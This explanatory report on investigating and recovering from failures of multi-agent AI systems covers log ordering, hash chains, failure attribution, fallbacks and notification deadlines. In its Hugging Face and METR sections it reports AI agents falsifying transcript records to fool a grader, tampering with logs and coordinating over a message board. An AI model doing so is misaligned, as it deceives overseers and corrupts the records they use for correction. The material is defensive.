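In 1978 Leslie Lamport described a way to order events without relying on any clock. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same agent, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt. If A happened before B and B before C, then A also happened before C. In the example, this gives the order A, B, C, D, E, whatever the clocks show.

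Agents can record this order as they work. Each agent keeps a counter, adds 1 for every event and sends the current value with each message. The receiving agent takes the larger of its own value and the one it received, then adds 1. An event that happened before another always has the lower counter, but a lower counter does not prove that an event happened before the other. For example, F has a counter of 2 and C has 3, but no message connects them.

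Vectors resolve this with one counter for each agent, here in the order purchasing, planning, payment. An agent that receives a message takes the larger value in each position and adds 1 in its own. X happened before Y if no number in X's vector is higher than the matching number in Y's and at least one is lower. F is (2, 0, 0) and C is (1, 2, 0), so neither happened before the other. Opening the second supplier's file therefore could not have influenced the order for seals through any message in the logs.

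The same reasoning helps to correct the clocks. The planning agent cannot have received the price before the purchasing agent sent it at 9:05:00, but it logged the receipt at 9:02:01, so its clock must be at least 2 minutes and 59 seconds behind the purchasing agent's. A message from planning to purchasing would set an upper limit on the difference.

"Happened before" means only that one event could have influenced another. To test whether the price caused the order, investigators can rerun the planning agent in an isolated copy of the system, with $1.20 in some runs and $12 in others. The agent's answers vary, so each price needs several runs.

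METR lacked most of these aids. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times itself, and the remaining uncertainty affected its findings. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose method others adopted, but METR notes that this apparent order may result from errors in its timestamps.

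### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Anyone who can write to a log may be able to rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A change of a single character produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. For the log entry number *i*, with time *t*ᵢ and message *m*ᵢ, the system calculates

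*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash thus depends on every entry before it.

Suppose the first three entries record the price, the order and the payment, and somebody later changes the order from 40,000 seals to 4,000. An investigator who recalculates the second hash gets a result that differs from *h*₂. To hide the change, the culprit would have to replace *h*₂ and every later hash. A computer can do that in seconds, so a chain kept in one place offers little protection. The operator also has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody else, such as an outside firm, or in an account that neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change. If it does this every minute, the culprit can secretly alter or delete at most the last minute of entries.

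In its security guidance for cloud customers, Microsoft recommends keeping evidence in immutable storage, which blocks changes and deletions for a set period. The two measures work well together because the storage prevents most changes and the chain reveals any that still occur.

A valid chain with deposited hashes shows that nobody has altered the covered entries since the hashes were deposited. It doesn't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, that its time was right or that the log is complete. The $1.20 price would pass every check because the purchasing agent recorded exactly what was in the file. The chain also doesn't identify who wrote an entry, so each agent's gateway has to sign the entry with a secret key that the agent cannot use.

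In a readiness checklist published after the Hugging Face attack, SANS asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its records, or could only report that it had found no tampering. METR could not prove that nobody had tampered with the message board. It saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and considered it unlikely, but not impossible, that they had altered the board's records in any important way.

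### False transcripts in the Hugging Face case

METR found that at least 96 of the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, were false from the start because the recorded tool call or its result differed from what had happened.

The figure counts transcripts with at least one false record. The share of individual entries that were false was far lower, because each of these transcripts contained only a few false ones. The figure covers only agents that had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement, so it doesn't represent OpenAI's agents in general. It is also a minimum, because all the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

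The agents' reasoning shows that they wanted to fool the grader they expected to read their transcripts. METR saw no case in which an agent wrote of tampering with the transcripts to deceive human investigators. METR's figure of 20% for agents in the sample with an interest in tampering is another minimum, so the true share may be higher. The reasoning helped to expose the false records, and METR found no attempt to falsify it, but a response plan cannot count on agents leaving their reasoning intact.

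Agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. METR found no case in which an agent changed an earlier transcript entry, so keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach seems to have protected existing entries. New entries could still be false, because their information came from machines the agents had compromised. A hash chain would not have prevented this, since it only protects entries after they are recorded.

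Investigators therefore need records made outside the agents' machines. A gateway can log the requests that reach it, a host can log which programs run, and the bank can list the payments it has made. If the payment agent's log shows one payment of $48,000 and the bank's list shows two, staff should trust the bank's list until they can explain the difference. Outside records also have gaps. A gateway can't log requests that bypass it, and the bank's list doesn't show why the agent made a payment.

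### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Once the log is in order, somebody has to find where the failure began. Researchers have tried to automate this by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which agent and step were responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds that step. Agent accuracy requires only that the chosen step belong to the right agent, so it is never lower than step accuracy.

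Most of this research uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run (*FALAT*, 2026). In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* presented a method that models how an error passes from one step to the next. It had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When, and its step accuracy held up relatively well on longer logs. For every method compared, however, step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy.

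The benchmark's runs also came from an older model, GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and today's agents may fail in other ways. A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the successor's developers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. This establishes the cause by experiment instead of by human judgement. But an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

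A fair test must also withhold information that a real investigator would not have. *BLADE* (2026) evaluates methods without giving them the correct answer to the agents' task, and removes leftover data that would reveal where the benchmark's developers inserted the error. Staff may likewise have no correct result to compare with the agents' work in the first hours of a cascade.

A method that identifies a step close to the faulty one can still help an incident team. *DeFA* also counts answers within one or three steps of the right one, and *FALAT* allows up to five. If a method is reliable to within three steps, staff have to read seven entries instead of several hundred. They should use the result to decide what to read first, and confirm it by rerunning the suspected step.

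Who&When assigns every failure to an agent, which would be misleading in the case of the seals. That cascade began when a clerk misplaced a decimal point, but a method that has to choose an agent would probably blame the purchasing agent, even though it read the file correctly. Investigators should allow for the possibility that no agent was at fault. They should also expect several causes, since this cascade needed a wrong price, a planning agent that did not question it and a payment rule that checked only the amount.

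Finding out which agent wrote a message is easier than finding the decisive error, if the transcripts survive. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search for their origin. The searching agents found the exact action behind 93. For another six, they found the likely author but not the action, in some cases because the record was missing. They could not trace the last one.

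METR needed AI agents for this work because people could not have read so much text in the time available. It describes its agents as often unreliable. They made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR's agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its own agents lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. An organisation can reduce these risks by analysing its logs with a model from a different developer and checking a random sample of the findings by hand.

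### Chain of custody, personal data and retention

A copy of a log is weak evidence if nobody can say where it has been. For each item, the record of custody should state what it is, which system it came from, who copied it and when, its hash, and every later handover. In the seal cascade, staff had removed the incorrect note from shared memory by 10:05, so a copy must have been made before then to contain it. Suppose an engineer copies the memory at 9:57 and records the time and the copy's hash. If the company's lawyer receives the file that afternoon and calculates the same hash, the file has not changed in between. Everyone should then work on duplicates and leave the original alone. No agent that took part in the incident, or that shares credentials with one that did, should collect or handle the evidence.

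MITRE points out that the law affects what an organisation may collect, what it must collect and what a court will admit. Message logs are sensitive because agents copy whatever they read. The factory's logs could contain employees' emails, bank details and salaries, and OpenAI's contained credentials for Hugging Face. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary for its purpose. An organisation can restrict access to the originals, remove names from the working copies and record who opens either.

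Deleting a person's data from a hash chain would normally break it, because the later hashes depend on the deleted text. The organisation can avoid this by storing each message separately and entering only its hash in the chain. It should add a long random value to the message before hashing it, or someone could guess a short message, such as a salary, by trying every likely figure. If staff later delete the message and the random value, they can still verify the rest of the chain.

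How long to keep logs depends on how late a failure may come to light. The Medicare breach took 54 days to detect, so logs that a system deletes after 30 days would have lost its beginning. The official and semi-official periods are longer:

- The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for automatically generated logs of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.
- The joint advisory that Security Magazine describes tells organisations to keep critical logs for at least one year.
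- Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep the documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Their reports to the authorities have to cover the timeline, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause.

A company such as the factory could keep routine logs for a year and incident files for five. When someone declares an incident, staff should immediately switch off automatic deletion for every system that may be involved, and ask the model provider, the cloud host and affected suppliers to do the same. A provider may delete its records much sooner than the customer does, so the contract should state how long the provider will keep them.

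### METR's six days at OpenAI

An organisation may also have to give outsiders access to its evidence. METR's investigation is a useful precedent because its report describes the terms in detail.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of the ExploitGym test, which OpenAI had asked to include. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR accepted no payment apart from the AI credits. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

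OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in a private version, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so.

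The investigators spent the six days over three visits and had more data each time. On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 285. OpenAI later calculated that those 285 covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators could then verify that they had more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified records, which was one of the most important findings and would have been missing from a report based on the first selection.

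According to Johnson, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI research organisation GovAI, argues that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents were so limited in scope that they left important questions unanswered.

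In a footnote, the METR investigators acknowledge a conflict of their own, since METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions.

That admission is a reason to read the report's tone with some caution, although its figures on false records and missing data were unfavourable to OpenAI. A commercial firm would probably face similar pressure, since the company under investigation would normally be paying it. It would have more experience with network and host records, which METR's inquiry hardly touched. Both kinds of investigator could work on the same incident, with a group like METR examining the agents' behaviour and a commercial firm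 examining the break-in.

GovAI recommends that governments use the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, make developers attribute actions to agents more reliably, and specify which data developers must preserve. The United States has yet to do the groundwork for a list of required data. In November, NIST named evidence collection among its areas for further work.

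METR's difficulties suggest what the list should contain. Developers would have to record the time of every action, store logs where a container reset cannot erase them, and save every channel through which agents can communicate. They would also have to keep the model available for testing. METR could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, so the investigators could not put the model in the same situation again to see what it would do.

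## Keeping the work going without the agents

While investigators read the logs, the factory still has to pay its bills and get rubber seals. The clerk, fixed program or simpler system that replaces the agents also takes on their unfinished work and mistakes.

### Handing over a task

In the seal cascade, staff had halted the agents by 10:05. A buyer could then take over purchasing in six steps:

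1. **Confirm that nobody else controls the task.** If the agents can still order or pay, they and the buyer may both act on the same item.
2. **Sort the open items** into finished, not started and uncertain. The $48,000 payment stays uncertain until the bank answers.
3. **Rescue decisions that will soon be final.** The planning agent cancelled orders with two other suppliers. A phone call that morning may reinstate them, but by next week the suppliers may have sold the seals to someone else.
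4. **Check the information.** The buyer compares the price file with recent invoices before using it.
5. **Get separate access.** If staff cancelled the bank login that the agents used, the buyer needs another.
6. **Record the handover.** A named person accepts the task at a recorded time and logs every action, so that staff can bring the records up to date before the agents return.

The buyer also needs instructions. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends rehearsed runbooks (step-by-step procedures) that people can follow without any of the agents' infrastructure. AWS warns that contact lists go out of date and that organisations often store these runbooks in systems that depend on the same agents. Keeping a printed copy avoids the storage problem.

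### Choosing a fallback

The takeover times below are rough estimates for a fallback that staff have already prepared and tested.

| Fallback | What it needs | Time to take over | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe state** | A defined resting condition and a way to reach it without the agents | Seconds to minutes | The work stops, and the state may become harmful if it lasts |
| **Fixed rules** | A simple program with its own data and access | Seconds, if it is already running | It applies a rule to a case that the rule does not fit |
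| **Earlier software version** | Saved copies of the model version, instructions and tools, and data they can still read | Minutes | It has the same fault, or misreads newer data |
| **Another model** | A contract, tested instructions and access to the tools | Seconds to minutes | It fails for the same reason as the first model |
| **Human staff** | Trained people, logins and reference data | Minutes to hours | They are too slow, too tired or out of practice |

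Halting a payment queue for an hour does no harm, but if the halt lasts past payday, employees go unpaid. Each safe state therefore needs a time limit, after which another fallback must take over. For the factory, a fixed rule could order 5,000 seals a month from the usual supplier if the price is within 10% of the last invoice, and send everything else to the buyer. That would cover most months, and the buyer would handle only the unusual cases.

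AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* matches the fallback to the part that failed. If a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent tool, then offers a reduced service, then hands the task to a person. If the model fails, the system switches to another model. If the agents cannot coordinate, one agent does a simpler version of the job alone. AWS also recommends telling users when quality has dropped.

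The switches in AWS's example respond to errors and delays, such as a 50% error rate within a minute or five timeouts in a row. The seal cascade would meet neither condition. Automatic recovery can also undo a suspension. AWS suggests testing a failed service every 30 seconds and resuming when it responds, but an agent that staff have deliberately halted may still respond normally, so the suspension must lock the switch until a person releases it.

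### Knight Capital's old code

Returning to an earlier version can be unsafe even if the organisation has used it before. The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 when its trading software, an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, started running an old function again. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had stopped using the function, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

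In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, that setting still activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

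The old code was unsafe partly because the messages around it had changed. Before restoring an earlier version of an agent, staff should check that it still interprets current messages, tools and memory correctly. They should also test it on a few recent cases with known correct results.

Knight would have been better off with a safe state. It had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no check comparing the router's outgoing orders with its incoming ones. Halting 212 orders would have annoyed some customers, but the trading errors cost about $10 million a minute.

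### Why a second model can fail with the first

If the factory replaces its planning agent's model but not the price file, the new model also reads $1.20. The new model may also need the same broken tool or cancelled login, or run with the same provider and stop in the same outage. Models with similar training can share a blind spot, as the five fraud-detection agents did in the earlier bank example. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model often failed together, and warn that engineers therefore cannot estimate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the agents' separate failure rates.

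Suppose each of two models fails on 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of tasks. If instead a fifth of each model's failures come from a cause that always affects both, that cause makes both fail on 1% of tasks, and each model fails independently on another 4%. Both then fail on about 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 1.16% of tasks, more than four times the rate for fully independent failures.

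During an incident the first model has already failed, so staff need to know how likely the backup is to fail too. In this example the chance is 1.16/5, or about 23%, although the backup's overall failure rate is 5%. In the seal cascade the chance would be close to 100% until someone corrected the price.

The same problem limits a recommendation in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, NSA and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends redundant agents that check each other's outputs. These checks are much less useful if the agents share a model or a source. ASD's ACSC also recommends confirming critical facts against several sources, which would help more with the seals. Before switching to a backup model, staff can test it on the case that the first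 model got wrong.

### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

A model can also become unavailable without any fault in the customer's system. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that all customers would lose both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government gave approval on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

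Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, so getting the same model through a second provider did not work as a backup. A second Anthropic model was enough this time because the order did not affect the company's other models, but it would not have been if the order had covered the whole company. AWS's example of a model fallback has the same weakness because it switches from one Claude model to another.

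Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) shows how a temporary replacement can become permanent. The software company told customers that agents it had automatically moved to the older Opus 4.8 would stay there unless someone switched them back. The consultancy Gartner advised organisations to choose fallback models by the risk of each task rather than rely on the vendor's default. For example, the factory might accept an older model for sorting mail but want a person to approve payments.

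Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, customers on several subscription plans could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a restored model will behave as before or have spare capacity to clear a backlog.

The episode was a mild test of losing a supplier, because Anthropic had released both models only on 9 June and few companies are likely to have built essential work around them. Security teams seem to have lost the most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. An older model may be a poor substitute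 for this work, since customers wanted Mythos because it was more capable.

### Industrial process control

Factories and power stations have used layers of fallback controls since long before AI agents. Suppose a controller, a small computer with a fixed formula, keeps a chemical tank at 80°C by reading a thermometer and adjusting a steam valve many times a minute. An AI system may choose the target temperature to save energy. If staff suspend the AI system, the controller holds the last approved target. This fallback is the easiest to use because it is already running.

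In manual mode, an operator sets the valve's position and the controller stops adjusting it. This helps when the thermometer or the controller is faulty, but somebody has to watch the tank and react to every change.

A separate safety system cuts off the steam if the tank gets too hot, say above 95°C, but does not otherwise regulate the temperature. It needs its own thermometer, computer and shut-off valve. If it shared a thermometer with the controller and that thermometer stuck at 78°C, the controller would keep adding steam and the safety system would not cut it off. The safe position for a valve when power fails depends on the equipment. A steam valve should usually close, but a cooling-water valve may need to open. Agents should not be able to change the safety system's limits or switch it off.

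A safety system protects only against the dangers its designers foresaw. For example, it will not trigger if a batch spoils at a safe temperature. Stopping can also be expensive, so operators normally want the controller or manual mode to deal with a problem before the safety system has to act.

The changeover itself can disturb the process if an AI system has been moving the valve directly. A common type of controller sets the valve opening *u*, in percent, as

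*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the target temperature minus the measured one, *K* is the strength of the response to that gap, and *I* is a correction built up from past gaps. Suppose the AI system has the valve 62% open when the tank is at 78°C. With *K* = 2, the first term is 2 × 2 = 4. If *I* still has an old value of 30, the controller will ask for 34%, and the valve will jump from 62% to 34% at the moment of the switch.

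To prevent the jump, the controller sets *I* to 62 − 4 = 58 just before it takes over. Its first output is then 62%, and it adjusts the valve gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The same calculation works when an operator hands the valve back from manual mode.

However, a smooth handover can preserve a mistake. If the AI system opened the valve to 62% because of a bad reading, the controller starts from that position. The operator should then pick a position known to be suitable and move the valve there at a limited speed. Moving from 62% to 34% at 4 percentage points a minute takes seven minutes. The operator must also check the target, because the controller will follow it even if it is wrong. If the tank is already close to its limit, the operator should shut off the steam at once.

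### Official guidance on manual control and responsibility

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote, covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies tell operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for when to stop using the AI system, such as a drop in its performance, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their safety and incident procedures. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

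The agencies are blunter about large language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They say most current uses of these models are in business networks, away from the equipment. That separation doesn't remove all the risk, because a business agent can still order the wrong chemical or cancel a repair.

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise buyers to make sure they can turn AI features on and off, and to ask whether the product can work without the vendor's cloud. If it can't, staff who cut the connection during an incident may also disable the machine.

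ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to people, but also that they keep part of their service running when some functions fail. An uncertain payment agent cannot both stop and continue with the same payment, so a plan has to specify which it should do for each task. The simplest test is whether staff can reverse the action. ASD's ACSC also recommends restricting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude the factory's payment agent.

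Both documents leave people responsible. CISA and its partners state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety around equipment. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, and to let designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Neither document says how many people a manual fallback needs or how long they can keep it up. Without those figures, an organisation may assign responsibility to someone who cannot realistically do the work.

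### How much work staff can take over

Suppose 600 cases arrive each hour and agents handle all of them. Staff can handle 120 an hour. During a four-hour suspension, 2,400 cases arrive and staff finish 480, which leaves 1,920 waiting. If the agents return and handle 900 an hour while 600 still arrive, the backlog shrinks by 300 an hour and is gone after 6.4 hours.

In general, if *d* cases arrive each hour, staff handle *s*, the suspension lasts *T* hours and the restored service handles *r*, the time to clear the backlog is

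*T*(*d* − *s*)/(*r* − *d*).

The formula requires *r* to be larger than *d*. Small changes to the other figures make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Cases waiting at restart | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,920 | 6.4 |
| Staff keep helping after the restart | 1,920 | 4.6 |
| Demand is 10% higher after the restart | 1,920 | 8 |
| Agents return at 600 an hour and staff keep helping | 1,920 | 16 |
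| Agents return at 600 an hour without help | 1,920 | Never |
| Staff drop half of the new cases during the suspension | 720 | 2.4 |

Agents that normally run close to their limit have little spare capacity to clear a backlog after a suspension. The backlog also gives managers a reason to restart the agents too early and run them faster than usual, when staff know least about how the agents will behave.

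The order of work also matters. If staff take cases in order of arrival, a case that arrives 48 minutes into the suspension waits 3 hours and 12 minutes, however urgent it is. Suppose that 90 of the 600 hourly cases are urgent, 210 can wait until tomorrow and 300 are optional. Staff can do all the urgent cases as they arrive and 30 others each hour. Dropping the 300 optional cases cuts the backlog to 4 × (300 − 120) = 720. If 150 cases an hour were urgent, staff could not keep up with them in any order, and the plan would need more staff or a fixed rule for handling some of them.

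The first tasks to drop are therefore those nobody will miss if they are never done, such as a routine forecast that tomorrow's will replace. The factory could stop its daily price comparisons and still receive deliveries, pay wages and reorder parts that are about to run out. ASD's ACSC suggests organisations consider eliminating low-value processes before using agents for them. A list of tasks to drop in an emergency is a good place to look for such processes.

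Staff can rank the remaining cases by the harm prevented per hour of work. Suppose a disputed invoice costs $40 for each hour of delay and takes 30 minutes to settle, while an unconfirmed order costs $15 for each hour of delay and takes five minutes to confirm. In one hour, a person can settle two invoices, which stops losses of $80 an hour, or confirm twelve orders, which stops losses of $180 an hour, so the confirmations should go first. Danger to people overrides this calculation, as does a deadline after which the loss becomes permanent.

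### Norsk Hydro by hand

The Norwegian aluminium and energy company Norsk Hydro had to work without its computers in 2019, after criminals encrypted them and demanded a ransom. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, the attack of 19 March affected 32,000 employees and operations in 40 countries. Hydro shut down all its network links and servers. Most of the company then had to manage for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown out every computer and mobile phone, as its communications chief, Halvor Molland, put it.

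Output varied widely between divisions. The figures come from Hydro's 19 March notice, its 21 March notice as reproduced by finanzen.at, and its *Update on cyber attack March 28*.

| Division | 19 March | 21 March | 28 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| **Primary Metal** | Normal, with more manual work in Norway | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
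| **Rolled Products** | Production problems, some stoppages | Mostly normal | Normal, with more manual work |
| **Extruded Solutions** | Production problems, some stoppages | About 50% of capacity | 80% to 85% in three units, 40% to 50% in the fourth |

Keeping systems separate explains part of the difference. Norwegian rules required Hydro's hydropower plants to keep their systems apart from the company's main IT platform, and the attack did not reach them. Most factories could also run their machines without the platform, but not for long, because they could not see their order books or customer lists.

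A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, kept working almost normally after a cyber-attack because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed out all the orders every Monday. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* confirms that the latest printout was only hours old when the attack came early on a Tuesday. At another plant, customers sent orders to employees' personal email accounts, and staff printed them using old computers from storage. Salespeople with nothing else to do carried the printed orders to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

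Hydro still lost more than NOK 800 million. Its experience applies to agents, except that after an agent cascade staff may have all their data and not know which of it is wrong. The attack locked Hydro out of its data, but the printed orders were correct. A weekly printout also helps after a cascade, provided somebody made it before the error began.

### Losing and regaining manual skill

Some of Hydro's machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to share what they knew. Molland thinks headlines about pensioners saving the company were exaggerated, but he concedes that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that some manual controls were worth bringing back.

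CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, but give no measurements. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured how doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

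Automation erodes some skills more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a buyer who takes over from agents would probably find it easy to fill in an order form but might have trouble noticing an absurd price.

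Neither study measured how far practice restores lost skills. Experiments on memory since the 19th century have found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Short refresher sessions may therefore be enough for staff who used to do the job, but people hired after the agents were deployed need full training. Practice should include finding faults as well as routine work. CISA and its partners suggest teaching operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they see and hear.

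Regular manual work is a simple way to keep the skill. In the capacity example, suppose 20 staff each handle six cases an hour. If the system sends them 2% of cases at random, they get 12 an hour between them, or 24 each in a 40-hour week, which takes a tenth of their time. A few of those cases should contain planted errors.

The practice also shows how fast staff now work. If the figure of 120 cases an hour dates from before the agents took over, and staff can now handle only 80, a four-hour suspension leaves 2,080 cases waiting instead of 1,920.

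## Deadlines for notifying authorities

One agent cascade can trigger several notification deadlines, not all of which run from the same event. An EU bank's deadline runs from when it classifies the incident as major, while a US-listed company's runs from when it decides the incident matters to investors. Most laws that set these deadlines are older than AI agents, and the newer AI laws mainly bind companies that develop or sell AI. A factory that only uses agents would therefore usually have to notify authorities under general data, cybersecurity and securities laws.

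### The rules and their clocks

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are state laws on frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services such as energy and health care, and DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers EU financial firms. CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What starts the clock | First deadline | Later reports | Recipient | In force on 6 December 2026? |
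|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Frontier model developers | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has already hurt somebody | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer may amend its report | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, police or another safety agency | Yes |
| **RAISE Act** (New York), **SB 315** (Illinois) | Frontier model developers | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | None fixed | State authorities; in New York, a new office called DIGIT | No, from the start of 2027 |
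| **AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Under the Code, every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | EU AI Office | Yes |
| **AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | National market surveillance authority | Not in practice; the high-risk rules are postponed |
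| **GDPR, Article 33** | Whoever decides how the personal data are used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours | In phases, as facts emerge | Data protection authority | Yes |
| **NIS2, Article 23** | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours after awareness; final report a month after that | National cyber response team or authority | Yes, through national laws |
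| **DORA, Article 19** | Banks and other financial firms | A "major" computer-related incident | Classification as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after that | National financial supervisor | Yes |
| **CIRCIA** | Larger organisations in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Promptly, when important facts emerge | CISA | Apparently not; the duty needs a final rule |
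| **SEC, Form 8-K** | Companies that file US domestic reports | A material cybersecurity incident | The company decides that it is material | Four business days | An amended filing for facts that were missing | SEC, and so the public | Yes |

Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines in place of Article 55's "without undue delay". They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

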